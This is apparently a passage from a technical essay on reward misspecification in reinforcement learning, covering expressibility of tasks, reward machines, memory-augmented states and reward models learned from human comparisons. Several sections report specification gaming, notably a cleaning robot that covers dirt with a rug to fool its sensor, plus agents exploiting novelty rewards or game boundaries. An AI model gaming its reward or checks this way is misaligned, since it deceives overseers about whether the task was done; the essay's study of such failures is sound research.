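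Averages can expose a problem even where no pair exists. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, no reward can express the rule of maximising the lower of two expected returns. Expected returns depend only on visits, so this rule ranks behaviours with the same visits equally, and there is no pair to find. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the best policy flips a coin at every step. Its visits are the average of those for "always A" and "always B", the two worst policies. If the coin flip is on the good list and the other two are on the bad list, Miura's condition shows that no reward works.

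### Dirt under a rug

A recent experiment illustrates the procedure with a trained agent. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A cleaning robot could move, vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time, empty it into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The reward came from a simulated sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty, including any covered by a rug. The true measure of performance was the number of pieces of dirt that reached the bin.

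The agent was a neural network trained for 500 episodes on the sensor reward with potential-based hints. It finished with a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24 and a true score of 0. It covered dirt twice and delivered none.

Poor training does not explain this. Osei had written two simple policies by hand and run them on 20 random layouts. One hid all the dirt it stood on, and the other delivered dirt to the bin. The hiding policy had an average final sensor reading of 24.0 and a true score of 0, while the delivery policy had 23.9 and 3.6. Even perfect maximisation of the sensor reading would therefore not have favoured the bin.

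The state does not explain the bad reward either, because it records the contents of every cell, including rugs, as well as the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt. A reward of 1 for emptying the vacuum at the bin while carrying dirt depends only on that state and the current action, and it equals the true measure. The expressibility gap is therefore 0, and the bad reward comes from the designer's choice of what to measure.

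This verdict assumes that the reward may use the whole state. If a real robot's owner had only the sensor, no reward based on its readings could distinguish a clean floor from a covered one. Osei says that the true objective is unavailable for training in the setting the experiment imitates. But the proposed repair is a penalty of 2 each time the robot covers dirt or ends an episode with dirt still in its vacuum, and anyone who can detect these events can also detect a delivery. Osei proves that the sensor's total gain equals deliveries plus penalised events, so a penalty of 1 per event would have given the true score exactly. The end-of-episode penalty even needs a clock, which the agent's state lacks and a reward for deliveries would not need.

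A second agent was trained with the penalty, 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning and 300 more episodes of training. It covered nothing and finished with a sensor reading of 23 and a true score of 2 out of 4. Osei says it also abandoned no dirt, but the accounts for the run contain one penalised event, which must be a piece of dirt left in the vacuum at the end. The remaining shortfall looks like a result of poor training, since the new reward favours delivering all four pieces if 40 steps are enough.

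The evidence is limited. Both agents trained on one small layout, and each agent's scores come from a single final run. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because only the second agent had demonstrations. In an earlier version where new experience overwrote the demonstrations, the second agent's true score fell back towards the first agent's. The first agent's figures are also inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a reading of 23 means that three pieces of dirt disappeared from view, but the accounts list only two. These problems do not affect the diagnosis, which is based on what the state contains.

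### Both faults at once

Even when the expressibility test shows that no reward can express the task, the designer may have written a worse reward than she had to. If she can score policies on the true measure, she can find the best policy with memory, the best deterministic policy without memory, and the policy that maximises her reward. The difference between the first two scores is unavoidable, because she can make any deterministic policy over the state optimal but cannot do better than that. Her mistake accounts for the difference between the second and third. In the two-action task where the first action can slip, the three policies succeeded 100, 80 and 20 percent of the time.

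The trained agent's score is a poor substitute for the third number. In that task, Alice mistakenly rewarded action 1 at both choices. An undertrained agent that still chose its second action at random would succeed half the time, which would hide much of her mistake.

Mixed cases also occur outside toy problems. Dharna and colleagues include one in their collection, an agent that learned to play the video game Pokémon Red. Its developer, Whidden, wanted it to explore, and rewarded it for every screen that did not closely match an earlier one. A reward based on the current screen alone could not do this, because whether a screen is new depends on the past, so Whidden kept an index of earlier screens. The agent then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing screens that counted as new. Raising the novelty threshold fixed the problem. The reward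 therefore needed memory, but once it had that, the remaining fault was an error in how it measured novelty. A diagnosis has to test the information that the reward uses, not just the current screen.

Other failures seem to involve the environment instead of the reward. Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II learned to leave the area where they had control, because the game's own competent program then took over and won battles for them. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues list it as an environmental flaw. They add that they would have listed it as a flawed reward if the team had penalised the agents for leaving. Classifying a failure by its repair makes the classification depend on which repair the team happened to choose. The counterfactual avoids this by keeping the environment fixed. If the state showed where the units were, a penalty for leaving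 could have matched the task, so the reward could have been improved even if moving the boundary was easier.

### What the designer believed

Even when a reward that matches the task exists, it may look wrong to the person who has to write it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) attributes bad rewards to the user's beliefs about the agent. The user has expectations about which states the agent should visit or avoid, and she chooses a reward that would meet them in the world as she imagines it. The reward is misspecified if some optimal policy in the real world violates an expectation. This can happen because she misunderstands what the agent's actions do or mispredicts how it will respond to the reward. Many of the people who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty mispredicted the agent's response.

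In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed them up. She rewards pressing the switch she thinks is safe, so the agent presses it and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the other switch would work, but she would reject it. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes no reward both satisfies the user and produces what she wants, and they conclude that it makes no sense to look for her one "true" reward.

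The example works only if rewards attach to the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would satisfy the user and also lead the agent to the right switch, whichever one that is. Her reward is a designer error by the counterfactual in any case, since a better one existed for the real environment. The framework also explains the error, which matters for fixing it because practice at writing rewards will not help someone who is wrong about the switches.

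Mechergui and Sreedharan turn the idea into an algorithm that infers the user's expectations from the reward. It assumes the user's picture of the environment is known. Any state that no optimal policy visits in that picture may be one she wants to avoid, and any state that every optimal policy visits may be one she wants the agent to reach. The algorithm looks for a policy in the real environment that satisfies all of these possible wishes. Where they conflict, it queries the user, for example about whether the agent really needs to avoid a particular state.

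The tests covered five kinds of grid, each in four sizes. The new algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and always took less than five minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This comparison favours the new algorithm, because only it could ask questions and the simulated user always answered correctly.

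Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude slips such as a bug in the reward's code, where the user's beliefs are correct but the program does not match them. The expectations they consider concern how often the agent visits each state, so these alone cannot distinguish two behaviours that make the same visits in a different order. A user who wants the agent to visit several places in sequence needs extra states that record its progress.

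## When does a richer state fix the problem?

Adding information to the state, usually a summary of the past, is called state augmentation. Extra states that record progress are one form of it. Augmentation can make a task expressible when the designer cares about a difference between two histories that the current state does not show. In the task of using each of two actions once, the state at the second choice is the same whichever action came first, so no Markov reward expresses the task.

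One bit of memory is enough to fix this. Alice splits the second choice into two states, "action 1 came first" and "action 2 came first", and gives 1 point for taking the action not yet taken. Ignoring discounting, every policy that uses each action once now has value 1, and every other policy has value 0. The acceptable policies are also connected now. "Start with action 1, then take whichever is left" and "start with action 2, then take whichever is left" are neighbours because they differ only at the first choice.

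When the first action slips 20 percent of the time, adding the bit raises the success rate of the best policy that depends only on the state from 80 to 100 percent, provided the policy can see the bit. If Alice's program uses the bit only to calculate the reward, every run gets the correct reward, but the agent still cannot tell whether the first action slipped and remains limited to 80 percent.

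Adding memory to the state does not correct a designer's mistake. In the grid boat race, a suitable reward can already be defined from the boat's position and move, so recording its earlier moves would not fix the points given for the arrows.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a standard way to add this kind of memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite-state machine with five parts:

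- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the machine state in which every run starts;
- F, a set of final machine states;
- δ_u, a rule that gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just happened;
- δ_r, a rule that gives the reward.

In the simplest version, δ_r returns a number that depends on the machine state and the latest events. A separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), returns the events that happened at each step in the environment.

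For the task "fetch the key, then open the door", two events are enough: reaching the key and reaching the door.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key) | key | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (no key) | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has key) | door | finished | 1 |
| u₁ (has key) | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Reaching the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the reward is not Markov over the agent's position, but it is Markov over pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use these pairs as the states of a new MDP, the product of the environment and the machine. When the agent takes action a in (s, u), the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability and the machine moves to u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)). Every policy over the pairs has the same expected return in the product as in the environment with the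 machine attached, so standard learning algorithms work on the product.

Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 of a four-cell corridor, with the key in cell 1 and the door in cell 4. If the agent sees only its cell and does not choose at random, it always leaves cell 2 in the same direction. If it goes left, it never reaches the door, and if it goes right, it arrives without the key. In the product, the agent can go left without the key and right with it. It then opens the door on its fourth step, so with γ = 0.9 the policy's value is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

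A finite machine can only sort histories into finitely many classes, so, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a cell. It can count up to a fixed limit, but each extra number requires another state.

If none of a simple reward machine's events marks the situation the designer wants to reward, the machine cannot reward it, even when an ordinary Markov reward could. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* proposes a variant that does not need a separate labelling function.

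### Remembering how much the agent has earned

Some tasks need a running total instead of a list of events. Skalse and Abate describe one example, a choice between a sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If the designer values a total by its square root, the sure reward is worth √5, or 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, or 1.66, so the sure reward is better.

If the agent made only this one choice, the designer could replace each payoff with its square root. But Skalse and Abate note that whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on what the agent has already earned. An agent with earlier earnings of W compares √(W + 5) for the sure reward with the average of √(W + 11) and √W for the gamble. The sure reward is better when W is below 10.125, and the gamble is better above that. At W = 20, for instance, the sure reward gives 5.00 and the gamble 5.02.

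Adding W to the state solves this. For each payment r, the designer sets the new reward to

√(W + r) − √W.

Over a run that starts with no earnings, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total, because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent therefore prefers the sure reward when W is 0 and the gamble when W is 20. With a discount factor below 1, the state must also include the time step. W is then the discounted total, and the reward becomes [√(W + γᵗr) − √W]/γᵗ. Dividing by γᵗ offsets the discounting, so the intermediate terms still cancel.

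The value of the extra state depends on the case. In an original calculation, suppose the agent first receives either 0 or 20 with equal probability and then makes the choice above. An agent that sees its earnings achieves an average utility of 3.628. One that does not see them should always take the sure 5, which gives 3.618. If the designer forgets about risk and rewards the money itself, the agent always gambles and achieves 3.339. The missing memory lowers average utility by 0.010 and the designer's mistake lowers it by a further 0.279, so here a better reward over the original state would recover nearly all of the loss.

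### Objectives with different discount rates

Memory can be necessary even when every objective has its own Markov reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives the following values:

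| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov combination of them satisfies all of the following conditions in general. The preferences of each objective, and the combined preferences, must satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice. They must also be consistent over time, so that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans matches tomorrow's ranking. The combination must be indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent, and each objective must have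 some influence on it.

The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. Consistency over time then requires the combined discount factor to equal each objective's discount factor, which is impossible if those factors differ. If they are all the same, a weighted sum of the rewards works.

Pitis lets the weights change and stores one extra number per objective. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working every day from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. Storing the whole history would also solve the problem, but over 30 days there are more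 than a billion possible sequences of work and play.

This remedy commits the agent to the first day's plan forever, even if people's priorities change. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of earlier preferences fade. How quickly it should fade is a judgement about whose preferences count, which the theorem does not determine.

### How little memory is enough?

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest memory that a given set of preferences needs. The method merges two histories when they meet three conditions:

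- they end in the same environment state;
- the decision maker values every future plan equally after either history;
- they still meet the first two conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

In the two-action task, "action 1 came first" and "action 2 came first" fail the second condition, because taking action 2 next completes the task in one case and ruins it in the other. Alice therefore needs only the one bit. In the key task, two routes to the same cell can be merged if the agent arrives with the key on both or on neither.

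Haskell proves that no smaller memory of this kind can reproduce the preferences, and that the best policy over the reduced state is as good as any policy that uses the full history. The second result requires the available actions to depend only on the reduced state. If earlier choices affect which actions are available, the state has to record that as well.

These theorems apply to problems with a fixed number of steps and take the designer's preferences over whole histories as given. A designer who knows what she wants can use them to work out how much to record in the state, but they are less useful to one who has not noticed that the past matters.

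### The record has to be available after training

An ordinary agent that has finished learning no longer needs a reward signal, because its policy depends only on the state. If the state includes the total reward so far, the agent needs that signal for as long as it acts. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that earlier research overlooked this.

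In one example, an agent collects two kinds of reward, and the designer wants the lower of the two totals in each run to be as high as possible. The first step gives the agent 4 of one kind, chosen at random, and the agent then picks which kind to receive 4 of next. If it can see what it has received, it picks the other kind, and the lower total is always 4. If it cannot, it picks the same kind again half the time, which leaves the lower total at 0, so the average is 2. Maximising the lower of the two expected returns is a different goal, which cannot be expressed as a single reward however much memory the agent has.

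This matters for robots that train with equipment they will not have later. Vamplew and Foale mention laboratory robots whose rewards came from thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers. Even if a robot keeps such sensors, they can fail.

One substitute is a model that predicts the rewards, but in this example the model predicts the average first reward, which is 2 of each kind. The agent cannot tell from this average which kind it actually received, so it still scores 2 on average. Vamplew and Foale then add another first action, which leads to a guaranteed 3 of each kind. An agent trained with the real rewards would ignore this option, since it can score 4. An agent that will have only the predictions should take it and score 3 every time. The designer should therefore train the agent with the same information it will have when it is deployed.

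The same applies to reward machines. The agent's policy depends on the machine's state, so something must keep detecting events after training ends.

### Learning what to remember

Extra memory also makes learning harder. Combining an environment that has 1,000 states with a machine that has 10 gives up to 10,000 states, and each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose a way to reduce this difficulty when the agent knows the machine. After each step in the environment, the agent calculates what would have happened in every machine state and learns from all of these cases at once.

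A designer who does not know what to record can give the agent a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, and let training determine what the network retains. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested five such networks and one without memory on three tasks, training each network ten times on each task.

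In one task, the agent has to follow an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it needs to remember where the path goes. When only reaching the end earned a reward, the networks with memory succeeded 14 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the network without memory. Adding a reward of 0.1 for progress along the path raised the success rates of two newer designs, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, to 75 and 67 percent. The older GRU and LSTM designs reached only 31 and 26 percent.

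A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path reduced every network's success rate to 0. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy did not change. But the agents learned to stay on cells they already knew were safe and never found the path. An exploration bonus for unfamiliar observations brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between 55 and 59 percent. Training therefore caused the failure, though a designer could easily have taken it as evidence that the task needed still more memory.

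No network was best at every task. RetNet did well on the path task but never repeated a sequence of ten symbols backwards, which GRU and LSTM did about 90 percent of the time. The experiments used small tasks and a single learning algorithm, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. But the results show that an agent with the capacity to remember won't necessarily learn to remember the right thing.

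An agent can also infer a reward machine from the rewards it receives. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) study the case where these rewards are noisy in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the full version of work first published in 2022. In their mining example, the agent has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then the market, where prices vary. Two identical runs can earn different amounts, so no ordinary reward machine fits both. Even when one fits the data, it tends to be very large because it encodes random variation as part of the task.

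A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number. The learning algorithm keeps the runs that contradicted its earlier machines. It then looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards lie within a known margin of error of every reward in those runs. In mining and farming tasks with noisy rewards, this method learned the best policy, while an earlier method that assumed exact rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. Without noise, the two methods did equally well.

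Corazza and colleagues prove that their algorithm eventually finds a machine with the right average rewards, provided that noise never hides a difference between two averages. The algorithm can find the memory needed for a reward that already depends correctly on the past, but the designer still has to supply that reward.

### False alarms

The algorithms so far assume that the agent knows which events have happened. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading even a good detector can be. In its example, an office grid has 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor for the machine is right 99 percent of the time, both in cells that have one and in cells that don't.

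In 10,000 visits spread evenly over the grid, about 185 are to a coffee machine, and the sensor fires on 183 of them. It also fires on about 98 of the other 9,815 visits, so it is right only about 65 percent of the times it fires.

A reward machine can make such errors last. In the key task, a single false "key" signal moves the machine to "has key", and nothing moves it back. The agent would then head for the door without the key, and the machine would reward it for arriving. If the key detector gives false alarms on 1 percent of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 63 percent.

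To limit the damage, Parac and colleagues have the agent track a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. Their system also learns the machine from the uncertain signals. It performed about as well as systems with handmade machines and better than recurrent networks. However, it assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is supervising.

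### New places to make a mistake

A designer who uses a reward machine has to choose the events, the transitions and how to detect the events, as well as the numbers an ordinary reward requires. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) gives much of this work to AI models. A language model writes the machine from a description of the task, and a second model, which can interpret images, detects the events. On three kinds of task, including robotic manipulation, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with other methods of getting rewards from an image model.

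The system also uses basic physical facts to catch false alarms. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a mistaken "drawer open" signal cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked. But someone still has to supply correct labels for some of the runs, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues compare the image model's labels with them to estimate how often it is wrong.

A mistake in the machine's transitions can recreate the boat race problem. Suppose the designer of the key task adds a "drop" event that returns the machine to "no key", and encourages the agent to pick up the key by giving 0.5 each time it does. With γ = 0.9, an agent that repeatedly picks up the key and drops it earns 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. Picking it up once and opening the door earns less than 1.5, so the agent never opens the door.

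Potential-based shaping fixes this if the designer assigns the potentials to machine states. Suppose the potential is 0.5 for "has key" and 0 for "no key". Picking up the key then adds 0.45, and dropping it on the next step subtracts 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45, so the loop adds no net reward.

Adding even one correct bit to the state can make a designer's mistake more harmful. In the two-action task where the first action can slip, the worst reward Alice could write without the bit led to a failure rate of 80 percent. With the bit, if she accidentally rewards repeating the first action instead of switching, the agent uses the bit to repeat it every time, and the failure rate rises to 100 percent. The expressibility gap is now 0, so all of the failures are due to her mistake.

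## Does learning the reward from people fix it?

A designer who does not trust herself to write a reward can have people judge the agent's behaviour and fit a reward to their judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this with comparisons. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system cuts short clips from its runs.
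2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equally good or say that they cannot compare them.
3. A neural network called the reward model adjusts its rewards so that the preferred clips have higher totals.
4. The agent trains on these rewards, which leads to new clips.

Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let G(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A. The model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

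P(A over B) = e^G(A) / (e^G(A) + e^G(B)).

If A's rewards total 3 and B's total 2, the model predicts that the person will pick A 73 percent of the time. The loss for one comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if they pick A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the average loss.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks with known rewards, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert.

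The designer doesn't have to write a formula for a backflip but still chooses the reward model's inputs. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, these were the current observation and action for the robotics tasks and the last four frames for the Atari games. The learned reward is therefore still a Markov reward over a state that the designer chose, and the expressibility gap stays the same. They note that a recurrent network could make the reward depend on the whole sequence instead.

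### Perfect comparisons can still teach nothing

The task of using each of two actions once shows how much this matters. The following calculation is original. Suppose Alice compares complete runs and never makes a mistake. As before, x_i is the reward for taking action i first and y_j the reward for taking action j second. Let a = x₁ − x₂ and b = y₂ − y₁. There are four pairs of one good run and one bad run:

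| Alice's choice | Difference in total reward |
|---|---|
| 12 over 22 | a |
| 21 over 11 | −a |
| 12 over 11 | b |
| 21 over 22 | −b |

The reward gets a pair right when the difference is positive, so it gets at most two of the four right. This is also why the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient stayed at 0 on this task.

A pair with difference d has a loss of log(1 + e^−d). The first two rows together have a loss of

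log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + e^a) = log(2 + e^a + e^−a),

which is smallest at a = 0, where it equals log 4, or 2 log 2. The same holds for b. If Alice compares all four pairs equally often, the average loss is therefore at least log 2, or about 0.693, which is what a model would get by always predicting a coin toss. The best fit gives all four runs the same reward, and a million more comparisons would not change it.

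Uneven data can hide the problem. Suppose three quarters of the comparisons involve run 12 and the rest involve run 21, with each group split evenly between the two bad runs. The best fit then has a = b = log 3. It predicts 75 percent of Alice's choices correctly, and its loss falls to 0.56, but it ranks run 21 below both bad runs. If 99 percent of the comparisons involve run 12, the accuracy rises to 99 percent, but the ranking is just as wrong. An agent that has already settled on policy 12 would produce data like this.

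A reward model that takes the whole run as input can give c points to runs 12 and 21 and 0 to runs 11 and 22. Its loss is then log(1 + e^−c), which is 0.007 for c = 5 and approaches 0 as c grows.

### Reward models that read the history

Developers of language models commonly use reward models of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes fitting them with the same Bradley-Terry formula, applied to pairs of answers instead of clips. Shang, Strauss and colleagues point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that the reward typically applies to a complete output. A reward model can therefore give higher scores to answers that mention each of two points exactly once. The language model also takes the text it has written so far as input, so its next words can depend on which point it has already covered.

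In robotics, early methods predicted rewards from the current state and action alone. According to *PrefMoE* (2026), researchers have since moved towards transformers, which can relate events far apart in a sequence, because people's preferences often depend on context.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, measured how much ignoring history worsens a reward model's predictions. In one of their tasks, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited a key zone, and the state records only its position. The reward models learned from each run's total reward, which a program supplied in place of a person. A model without memory predicted these totals with a mean squared error of 7.76, while three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49.

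The best memory model was also fairly robust to bad labels. On all but one measure, Early and colleagues had to shuffle at least 30 percent of the labels before it performed as badly as the memoryless model did with clean labels. During training, the agent received both the reward model's rewards and its memory. Agents given the exact reward but not the hidden information performed poorly, like the agent that had no information about whether its first action had slipped.

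A history-dependent reward model still has to learn which parts of the history matter. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judge with an automaton that ranks clips by how well they follow a required order of events. Its guarantee of a nearly optimal policy assumes, among other things, that the reward model is expressive enough. A Markov reward model fails this assumption on the two-action task. Someone also has to specify the automaton, and any mistake in it will carry over into the comparisons. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) instead infers a reward machine from states and information about the policy, without seeing rewards or event labels. It establishes which trajectories are sufficient for this and demonstrates the method on small grids.

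### People who disagree or cannot choose

Even when given the full history, an ordinary reward model gives each run a single number, so it cannot fit a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The three differences in reward add up to 0, so the average loss again cannot go below log 2. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles occur when a different attribute decides each comparison.

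A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the different types of annotator behind a dataset. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

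Sometimes one person has several goals and declines to choose between them. Christiano and colleagues dropped a comparison from the data when the person said the clips were incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats this answer as evidence of a conflict between goals. Its model gives each run one score per goal and predicts which of four answers the person will give: first, second, equal or incomparable.

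As an original example, suppose one drive is 3 points better than another on speed and 3 points worse on safety. A model that adds the scores computes a difference of 0, so it treats the two drives as if they were identical. With typical settings (a sensitivity to conflict of 1 and base scores of 1 for "equal" and 0 for "incomparable"), the new model gives "incomparable" a probability of 94 percent. For identical drives, "equal" is the most likely answer, at 48 percent.

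This flexibility makes the model harder to fit. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between scores, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that handles all four answers sensibly has a loss that is convex in this way. They also assume that the designer already knows how many goals there are.

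### What people judge when they compare clips

Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes that the preferences of the person watching satisfy a condition called additivity, which prevents a step from scaling the value of what follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that their weaker memorylessness condition is not enough to justify a plain sum, because it still allows such scaling.

People may also consider what will happen after the clip ends. *SP3O* (2026) gives the example of two clips with the same total reward, one of which ends closer to the goal. Most people would prefer the clip that ends closer.

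Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how a reward learned from people's judgments can go badly wrong. They assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Two one-step clips that start in the same state differ only in where they end. The standard method assumes that people consider only the rewards, so it records the value of each end state as that state's reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

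Their example has three states. An agent waits in the first until it can move on, pays 1 point at a halfway state, earns a large reward at the goal, and returns to waiting. It can also choose to stay at the halfway state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a one in 15 chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. Their formulas then give these numbers, with the learned reward shifted so that waiting is worth 0:

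| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |
| Average per step, going to the goal | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Average per step, staying halfway | −1 | 16.8 |

The agent stays at the halfway state forever, which is the worst it can do under the true reward. A correct Markov reward exists and the people gave honest answers, so the failure comes from the assumption about how they chose. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can cause the same failure.

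Something similar happened in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. But rewarding progress can also help. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent Christiano and colleagues trained on this feedback did better than one trained on the real score.

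One alternative assumes that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), this model fits human data better than summed reward and produces learned rewards closer to what people want. But summed reward is simpler to learn from, and much existing research depends on it. The paper therefore uses training and redesigned interfaces to bring people's answers closer to the chosen model. *SP3O* proposes a compromise that considers the future but requires people to know less about how the environment works.

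### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen. A high score on this test does not guarantee low regret, which is the true value lost by an agent that follows the learned reward. Suppose one run in 1,000 is a disaster, and a reward model ranks the other runs correctly but puts the disaster first. If a tester draws pairs at random, about 0.2 percent of them contain exactly one disaster, so the model is about 99.8 percent accurate, but an agent that perfectly maximises the learned reward will choose the disaster.

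Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a similar mismatch in three simulated robot tasks. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each task:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
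| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training does not explain the failures, because the agents scored higher on the learned reward than agents trained on the true reward did. Missing information does not explain them either, because Tien and colleagues added every feature needed to calculate the true reward. The comparisons came from the true reward, so human error was not involved.

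The clips covered too little of what the agent could do. In the feeding task, nearly all of them showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which kept falling as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. Irrelevant features made such errors more likely, and in the reaching task performance worsened almost in proportion to their number. Adding features to the state can therefore also make a reward model more prone to error.

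Collecting comparisons throughout training helps, because people then see the new behaviour the reward produces. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Some errors matter much less than others. Language models commonly learn by policy gradient, which has little effect on outputs the model hardly ever produces. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that wrong rewards for sufficiently rare outputs barely affect training. But the longer the training, the rarer the outputs must be for this guarantee to apply. The disaster in the example above might therefore do no harm in a short training run.

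An error in the learned reward can even help training. If a language model often gives a mediocre answer, rewarding that answer correctly can slow training, while rewarding it too little pushes the model towards better answers. Shang and colleagues built versions of the reward model's accuracy score that account for how much harm each error does. These usually predicted a language model's final performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that two reward models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how fast training with them improves the true reward. A reward model offers little guidance if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers a language model initially produces.

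### Treating a written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, the agent starts from the written reward but does not take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer writes a reward that works well in the environments she has in mind. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalise it.

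Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and w a candidate for the weights she intended. Let φ̃ be the features the robot would collect on average in the training environment if it followed w̃, such as the number of grass cells it would cross. The probability of each candidate is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and β is how good a designer Alice is assumed to be. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just because all of those rewards score well under it.

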